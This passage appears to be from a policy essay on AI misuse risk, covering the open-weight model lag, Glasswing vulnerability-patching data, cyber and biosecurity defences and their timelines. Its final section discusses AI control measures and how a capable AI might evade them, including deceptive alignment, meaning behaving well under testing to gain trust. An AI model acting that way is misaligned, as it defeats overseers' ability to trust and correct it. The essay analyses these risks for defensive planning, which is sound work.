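A limit on a fixed capability decayed in this way during 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance thought such capabilities could no longer be confined to benign users. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai had similar strengths, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

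The restriction had still given defenders about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its caution worked, but the episode fits Toner's account of what a temporary limit can achieve.

### Months of exposure

The race between attackers and defenders can be written as a formula:

E = max(0, A − (W + L))

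*E* is exposure, the time during which anyone can use the capability but the defence is not yet in place. *A* is the time needed to deploy the defence, *W* is the warning before the capability exists, and *L* is the lag between its first appearance and its free availability. Exposure is zero if *A* is less than the buffer, *W* + *L*.

Suppose a defence takes 18 months, the warning comes 3 months ahead and the lag is 6.5 months. The buffer is then 9.5 months, which leaves 8.5 months of exposure. The defence and warning times are illustrative, but the lag is close to a recent measurement for cyber capability. The last column below, *A* / (*W* + *L*), shows how much faster the defenders would have to work to finish within the buffer.

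| Case (times in months) | A | W | L | Exposure | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 3 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 times |
| No warning | 18 | 0 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.8 times |
| Open release delayed by six months | 18 | 3 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 times |
| AI progress doubles in speed and the buffer halves | 18 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 13.25 | 3.8 times |

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is better forecasting, which increases *W*, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. The second is limited, targeted nonproliferation, which increases *L*. She values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Open developers can also add to the delay themselves. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,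 Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work.

When Toner pressed advocates of nonproliferation, many turned out to want something similar. They expected AI to progress so quickly that limits would matter only for a short time, and they wanted to delay open releases by a year or two. Her objection that limits become less effective over the years is weaker against their position. But if progress were that fast, limits on a fixed level of capability would also lose their effect sooner.

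The formula counts months but doesn't measure how much damage each month brings. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up cyber risk without changing its nature. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of turbulence. If he is right, several months of exposure to this capability would be damaging but survivable, while the same period of exposure to a capability that helped someone start a pandemic could be far worse.

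### How far open models are behind

The lag is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. For cyber capability, Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into one scale. Most of them test how well a model can build exploits (working attacks on software flaws). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry and Lee, October 2026) compares the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models that had similar scores earlier. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

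Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open model to when the open model's weights were released. Several leading open models were between two and six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

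Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time since then. The exposure formula should use the lag on release day, because attackers can use a model as soon as they can download it. Epoch's estimate also counts back from the date of measurement, when GLM-5.3 had been available for about a month. GLM-5.3's lag at release was therefore closer to five and a half months, which would raise exposure in the starting case from 8.5 to 9.5 months.

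Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true lag is longer, but defenders outside the laboratories benefit from the extra time only if someone tells them what the private models can do.

Other measurements of general capability give roughly similar lags. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 study. But the measured lag varies considerably with the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This might be because developers can tune their models to public tests, in which case those tests make the buffer look shorter than it is.

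General capability is also an unreliable guide to any particular danger. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at release. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, to be about six months behind in general but only four months behind on cyber. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for AI-assisted bioweapons would have to measure models' bioweapons capability separately.

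Extrapolating from a trend in the lag is also risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### What faster progress does to the buffer

The last row of the table assumes that open and closed models both improve twice as fast, while open models stay equally far behind in capability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) provides figures to test the arithmetic. It measures capability by the length of task a model can handle, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For closed models this length doubled about every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)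 ≈ 1.74). If the doubling time halved and that ratio stayed the same, the lag would also halve, to 2.2 months.

Something like this may already have happened with cyber capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also found that the lag was 6–10 months for open models released in most of 2025, and had narrowed to 4–7 months by July 2026. Shrinking the older lag in proportion to the doubling time gives 3.5–6 months, fairly close to what AISI measured. This is only one comparison, and other causes could have produced the same change.

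Warning time can disappear even faster than the lag. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber scale. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026, but it was announced in April. A plan that counted on three months' warning might therefore have had no warning.

The lag can also grow if the leading laboratories pull ahead. If they double their speed, perhaps because AI is doing much of their research, while open developers continue at the old pace, the lag lengthens by one month each month. After a year, it would have grown from 6.5 months to 18.5. Even with only 1.5 months of warning, the buffer would then be 20 months, long enough to complete the 18-month defence.

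If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the threat from misuse therefore depends on which developers speed up. The buffer shortens if they all do, but it may lengthen if only a few laboratories do, provided defenders can use the new models or at least learn what they can do. A laboratory that far ahead would, however, create other dangers. There is little sign in the evidence from 2026 that the leading laboratories are extending their lead. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the cyber gap has "broadly held" since July. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

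Defenders may speed up as well. If they also worked twice as fast in the last row of the table, the defence would take 9 months and exposure would fall to 4.25 months. Toner thinks using the newest models to defend against older ones can work to some extent. However, AI does not shorten every part of the job equally. Suppose 8 of the 18 months are spent on analysis and programming, which AI halves, and 10 on buying equipment and training staff, which it does not shorten. The defence would then take 14 months, leaving 9.25 months of exposure. Even if AI eliminated the 8 months of analysis and programming, the remaining 10 months would be more than twice the 4.75-month buffer.

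### Several threats at once

The formula assumes that each threat has its own defenders. In practice the same security teams, regulators and ministers deal with many threats, so responding to one can delay the response to another.

Suppose two defences each need nine months of one team's full attention, and the warnings for them come a year apart. With a buffer of 9.5 months after each warning, the team finishes both in time. If AI progress is twice as fast, each buffer shrinks to 4.75 months and the warnings come six months apart. The team then finishes the first defence 4.25 months late. It cannot start the second until three months after the warning, and finishes it 7.25 months late. Hiring a second team would remove that three-month delay, but experienced people are hard to find quickly, and some decisions have to go through the same few officials.

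Institutions have struggled even with one kind of threat. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that infighting in Washington and industry confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. After the October disclosures, Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were under strain. He took this as a sign that the system was working. The strain also suggests that responders would have had little time for another emergency.

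Toner doubts that her strategy would be enough if progress were very fast. She imagines several new misuse threats arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and possibly the loss of control over superintelligent systems, and writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could overwhelm the defences if the buffer were too short or the necessary changes too hard to make. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

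She still thinks using whatever buffer exists is better than restricting access, but she limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to technologies that gave bad actors more powerful tools, but they have no experience adapting to machines more capable than humans.

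## Cyber and biological defences: what can be in place in time

Resilience plans are most detailed for cyberattacks and pandemics, so these give the best check on how long defences take to build. On cybersecurity, Toner wants governments to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, get the newest AI into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. On biology, she lists screening orders for dangerous material, faster disease detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better vaccines. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists as a sketch, with no timetable.

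### Why automatic flaw-finding might favour defenders

The optimistic argument about cybersecurity starts from fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone can download them. These tools became a standard part of defence, rather than helping attackers most, because defenders had them too and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

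In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) expects that if AI that finds software flaws is widely available, developers will run it on every new version before release, leaving attackers little to find. He expects some flaws to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to specify or because companies prefer new features to better security, but he thinks neither reason applies to software that keeps people alive. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic. His evidence is also thin, since it includes a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool.

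Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent. When a fuzzer reports a crash, someone with rare skills has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do that work itself. Even after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and everyone who runs the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that remains unpatched somewhere.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough. For a while, they write, attackers had such a large advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect the transition to AI to be rough as well.

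### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, has produced the best evidence on how quickly fixes follow discoveries. It began with about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

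These organisations were repairing their own code. Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has improved much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over a thousand open-source projects and keeps a public count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

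| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. Reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 3 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

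In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before details become public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the work were overloaded. The first reason now explains little. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39 percent of those flaws would have been fixed after more than five months.

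The numbers are disputed. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Between early September and early November, 15 fixes were added, while the list of findings grew by nearly 12,000.

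In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains most of the difference. VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. But he agrees with part of the criticism. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real covers only the 17 percent or so that outside security firms have checked, and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

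Maintainers have to check the rest. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, spent hours checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings and found only one minor flaw. According to VulnCheck, they later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Maintainers also often disagree with Claude about severity. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings.

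More than 1,600 of the findings were duplicates, which makes the programme look less productive. But if two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker probably can too. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover it.

Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project is much smaller. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checking each one and giving maintainers evidence they could reproduce. Of these flaws, 80 percent are now fixed. Cornelißen has an interest in making the project look good, and a small project can choose easy cases. Still, the result suggests that defenders gain more from a few well-documented reports than from many uncertain ones.

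### What could speed up the fixes

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used a publicly available Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched during the months of Glasswing. A company that owns its code can test a fix and release it the same day, without waiting for a volunteer maintainer to read a report.

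Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an attempt to spread that advantage. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with a newer Mythos model and receive suggested patches, but they cannot give the model instructions directly. This restriction makes the model harder to misuse, so Anthropic can offer it to many more defenders. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Other companies are working on repairs too, including the software company Red Hat, whose programme Poireault (2026) covered in October in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

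Maintainers still have too little time to patch all the flaws being reported. By May some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, so the delay comes from the number of flaws waiting rather than from slow individual repairs. To clear the November backlog within nine and a half months, the length of the illustrative buffer in the previous section, maintainers would have to work nearly five times as fast and also keep up with new reports.

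Defenders may not need to fix every flaw. VulnCheck knew of only two attacks on the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. If attackers use only a small share of flaws, defenders can concentrate on the dangerous ones. But attackers have been selective partly because turning a flaw into a working attack took skilled labour. As AI reduces the skilled labour needed, attackers may exploit flaws that were previously not worth the effort, and past attacks will be a poorer guide to which repairs can wait.

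### Installing the fix before the attack

A patch only protects people once they install it. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled software flaws that attackers were known to be using. CyberScoop reports that the organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

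These figures predate Mythos Preview. Verizon also found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a victim's network. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blamed patching backlogs more than attackers' use of AI, though they expected new models to make things worse. Resilience was therefore already declining before attackers had access to the most capable AI.

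Attackers are getting faster. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that became known to be under attack in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. That seems to leave enough time for a 43-day repair, but the median hides the worst cases. Attackers had used 23 percent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, when most users could not yet have installed a fix. (The share was 29 percent in 2025, so this particular problem had eased slightly.)

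Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's criticism of Glasswing, sees no sign so far that AI has caused a surge in attacks. Published flaws rose 45 percent in six months, but flaws newly known to be under attack rose only 10 percent. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier years. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. He concludes that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

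His data end in June 2026, though, when only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview. An open-weight model with similar strengths did not appear until September. The data show that defenders can have better tools for a while without a disaster following, but not what happens once attackers have the same tools.

Governments can demand faster patching. In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off less important ones. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and they had until 7 December to adopt the new timetable. An order like this takes months rather than years to introduce, and it makes sense when there are too many flaws to fix them all. But it doesn't bind hospitals, schools or private power companies.

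Installing patches quickly also carries risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. Organisations test patches before installing them to avoid this kind of accident. AI could shorten the testing, but a hospital would still need to find a safe time to restart its equipment.

### Hospitals, schools and utilities

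Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk. They consider Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme important but insufficient, and want public funding for AI-assisted security testing at institutions that cannot afford it.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were suppliers whose software others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing suppliers is efficient because one fix by a company that makes hospital software can protect all its customers. But the fix protects only customers that install it, and a rural hospital with one computer technician may take months to do so.

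Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model with similar strengths arrived about three months later.

Some defences work without patches. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, detailed logs, and logins that require a second proof of identity. A school can adopt these within months using existing products, and they also help against attacks that involve no AI. Offline backups and practice at working without computers limit the damage whatever flaw let the attacker in. Old equipment takes longer to secure. A water company may run pumps with control computers that the manufacturer no longer updates, and replacing them means buying new machines and shutting down parts of the plant.

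The Centre for Future Generations favours AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure because people can't respond fast enough to attacks at machine speed. That is a good reason to automate detection, but automated detection helps less in hospitals that are short of staff or have machines that cannot be updated.

### HAWK, the favourable case

HAWK is an example of how well defence can go when a flaw is found early. It was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, published by NIST, lists it among the nine schemes that remained after 18 months of evaluation.

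Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and one researcher who was not an expert in the field found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) put the running time at under four hours on a large server. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

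Anthropic privately told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The whole episode took only weeks, and no user had to do anything because nobody had deployed HAWK yet.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the scheme was not completely broken, but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. A researcher who had been working on attacks thought only a modest step had been missing, and a person reached similar results later the same week. AI probably brought the discovery forward rather than making it possible. For a scheme already in use, even a short head start could matter a great deal.

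A weakness in a deployed cryptographic scheme would take far longer to fix. In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035 for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant methods, and NIST published its first standards for such methods in 2024. That schedule was for an orderly change. An emergency would speed it up, but banks, phones and satellites would all still need new software or hardware.

Checking can also be slow. The same team used Mythos Preview to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The model took about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying the result. The full AES was not affected.

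HAWK therefore supports Buterin's view for unreleased software. Developers can remove many weaknesses cheaply if they first test their designs with the best available AI. HAWK provides little evidence about software already in use.

### Biological defences and their lead times

AI may make some biological knowledge easier to obtain, but Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get without controlling AI itself. If an outbreak begins anyway, other measures can detect it, slow it and protect people.

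Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies, which can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order matches a known danger. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, so a government mainly has to extend the practice to the rest. Making screening a legal requirement can take longer than setting it up technically, as it has in the US. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to rules that would have required federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen. The rules were due to apply from spring 2025, about 18 months after the order. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Nobody can measure how many attacks screening prevents, because attempts are so rare.

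**Early detection.** Ordinary laboratory tests look for known viruses, while sequencing the genetic material in wastewater or air samples can also reveal new ones. The United States has monitored wastewater nationally since 2020, mostly for known diseases, so part of the network already exists. Sequencing at a few airports or treatment plants could start within a year, but national coverage would need laboratories, staff and steady funding. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it when it is 32 times smaller, though this helps only if officials act on the warning.

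**Air cleaning.** Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs in indoor air, and most of these methods work against any airborne disease. Portable filters can be in a classroom within weeks, but refitting a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years. During a measles outbreak near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later trials in New York State and London found much less benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and in other untreated places.

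**Protective equipment.** Stockpiling masks and respirators is one of the quickest measures to put in place, provided that governments buy before demand rises. Reusable respirators last through a long outbreak. Early in 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million high-grade respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Respirators filter very well when they fit, but getting people to wear them is harder. In Bangladesh, a large campaign in 2020 and 2021 raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic Covid infections by about 9 percent.

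**Rapid vaccines.** Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, but no country authorised a fully tested Covid vaccine until December, when Britain authorised the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. Better AI could save little design time, since most of the eleven months went on trials and manufacturing. An international coalition, supported by the G7 governments, has set a target of 100 days for future vaccines. Meeting it requires factories and trial networks to be ready beforehand, and these take years to build. Toner also recommends vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, so that a defence exists before anyone knows the particular threat. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that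 used the same mRNA technology as Moderna's.

The measures are worth more together, because slowing an outbreak gives vaccine makers more time. Suppose each infected person infects three others, five days later. An outbreak then grows from 100 cases to a million in about 42 days. If masks and cleaner air halve transmission, so that each person infects 1.5 others on average, the same growth takes about 114 days. This would not stop the outbreak, but it would leave enough time for the first doses of a vaccine that met the 100-day target.

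### Could combined measures cut transmission 18 times?

Buterin makes a much bolder estimate. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that people could cut it by another factor of 3 if they learned immediately that they were infected and quarantined, and that simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he proposes. He thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

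The multiplication is right, but the conclusion about measles holds only towards the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1, and an outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1. A 10-fold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. For the original Covid virus, the number was around 3, so a little more than a 3-fold cut would be enough.

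Buterin gives no source for the three figures. The results from the 1941 classrooms happen to match his 4-fold effect for air, but those from the later trials do not. Testing can have the 3-fold effect only if it finds infections before people pass them on and those people can stay at home. His estimate for immune-system treatment is the hardest to check, since no such treatment is in general use.

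Multiplying the effects also assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. This assumption can fail if coverage is incomplete, for example because some buildings have no lamps. It can also fail if the gaps coincide, for example if the people who work in badly ventilated places are also the ones who cannot get tests or afford to quarantine. The table shows the total reduction, based on Buterin's three figures, when each measure reaches only part of all transmission.

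| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Gaps unrelated to each other | Gaps all in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 18 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 6.7 times |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Even if the gaps in the measures are unrelated, each measure must cover about 90 percent of transmission to reach the bottom of Buterin's range. Homes are a particular problem because lamps in schools and offices do not protect families there, and someone who quarantines at home can still infect the household. If a fifth of transmission happened at home and neither lamps nor quarantine affected it, the combined effect of all three measures would fall from 18 times to about 5.6.

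Measures can also reinforce each other. Fewer infections mean shorter queues for tests and more help for each person in quarantine, so testing and quarantine both work better. Nobody has tested this combination, so the right multiplier is unknown, but the measures can be worthwhile even if the estimate is wrong. At half coverage, a 2.9-fold cut would almost stop a virus like the original Covid strain.

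Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he counts on AI to speed up their deployment. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can also put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair reply to a scenario in which only the attacker benefits from progress. But an AI that ignores property rights can build on open land much faster than one that needs permission to enter millions of occupied buildings. Defenders would also need an AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and robots or workers to do the installation.

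### Sorting the measures by time

The times below are rough estimates. They assume that a government decides now and pays for the work.

| Time needed | Measure | Value if AI progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a year | Second proof of identity, stricter settings, offline backups | High, because ordinary criminals already attack hospitals and schools |
| Within about a year | Deadlines for patching the most dangerous flaws | High, if organisations can test patches first |
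| Within about a year | Stockpiles of respirators | Good in a natural pandemic, but stocks expire |
| Within about a year | DNA screening based on the rules already written | Modest, as a cheap guard against rare attacks |
| Several years | Replacing old control systems in utilities and hospitals | High, since they wear out anyway |
| Several years | National sequencing for new viruses | High in a natural pandemic |
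| Several years | Clean air in schools, hospitals and large workplaces | High every winter, through fewer colds and less flu |
| Several years | Vaccine factories and trial networks kept ready | High in a natural pandemic, but expensive to maintain |
| In five years only if AI speeds up deployment | Clearing nearly all the flaws that AI can find | High, through more reliable software |
| In five years only if AI speeds up deployment | Clean air and instant infection tests almost everywhere | Good, but perhaps not worth the cost of a crash programme |
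| In five years only if AI speeds up deployment | New vaccines ready within weeks | High in a natural pandemic |

Nearly everything in the table has some value without transformative AI, which supports the no-regret claim. Air cleaning perhaps has the strongest case, because it would prevent illness every year even if no attack or pandemic came. DNA screening does nothing against natural outbreaks, but it costs little. The respirators and spare vaccine factories are like insurance, in that a government might pay for them for decades without using them.

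The clearest exception is mass reporting of software flaws. A programme that sends maintainers thousands of unchecked reports can leave them less time to fix the dangerous flaws, so it can do harm whether transformative AI arrives quickly or slowly. Programmes can address this by paying for checking and repair as well as discovery.

In the fast case, the measures that governments can finish within a year offer limited protection. They make break-ins harder, give responders more time in an outbreak and block some easy routes to an attack. The measures that would do most against a very capable attacker take several years or depend on AI to deploy them. Governments can shorten the wait for the AI-dependent measures by doing the slow human parts early, such as approving designs for lamps and sensors, agreeing how regulators will judge a vaccine tested in weeks, and deciding who may repair abandoned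 open-source software. If transformative AI does arrive soon, defenders could then use it immediately.

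## When the AI system itself is the threat

Using transformative AI for defence assumes that the AI will do what the defenders want. Most people who design cyber and biological defences have human attackers in mind. A highly capable AI system pursuing its own goals might never need to break in, because its developer or customers may already have given it passwords, let it write their software and set it to watch for intruders. It could also run as thousands of copies and behave well while anyone was testing it.

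Some defences would work even if the attacker were an AI system. An offline backup is just as useful whoever destroyed the original, and a respirator filters a virus whoever released it. Defences that depend on telling friends from enemies, or on the attacker's fear of arrest, are much less likely to work.

### Keeping power away from AI systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think this has to end in disaster. For disaster to happen, more capable systems would first have to gain power, meaning the ability to change the world around them, and then people would have to lose control of those systems. They say people who fear superintelligence have little hope of preventing the first step, so they rely on alignment to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step.

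Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's tools come from older kinds of engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can access only what its current task requires. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when it crosses a preset limit. Designers can also make the agent's actions reversible, or have a simpler, more dependable AI monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

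A system that got past these controls would still face banks' financial checks, hardened networks and DNA screening. Suppose three layers of protection each miss one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one action in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same AI model runs all three layers, they may all miss the same actions, in which case one in ten would get through.

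Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would trust a system with important decisions before it had proved reliable in small ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and say research might show the risk to be zero.

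But a system might behave well in small matters so that people trust it with large ones, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can inspect a model's internals, which no employer can do with a dishonest employee, and better AI makes deception easier to detect. They also predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, it would be harder for a system to manipulate its supervisors.

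### Why the controls might stop working

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is important, but thinks it suits the early part of the transition, when AI is about as capable as people. In the branch of *AI 2027* where humanity survives, a mediocre control system helps by allowing time for something better.

For the later part, its members compare a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but a determined spy agency will find another way in. In ordinary computer security, people can assume that they know which people and software are on their side, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that the police and courts will outlast the attack. A hostile superintelligence might break all these assumptions. Spy agencies also make sure that their own staff are not working for the enemy, which is the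 counterpart of alignment. The comparison has little force if AI stays near the human level. It also doesn't show that control would be useless, since even Mossad sometimes fails.

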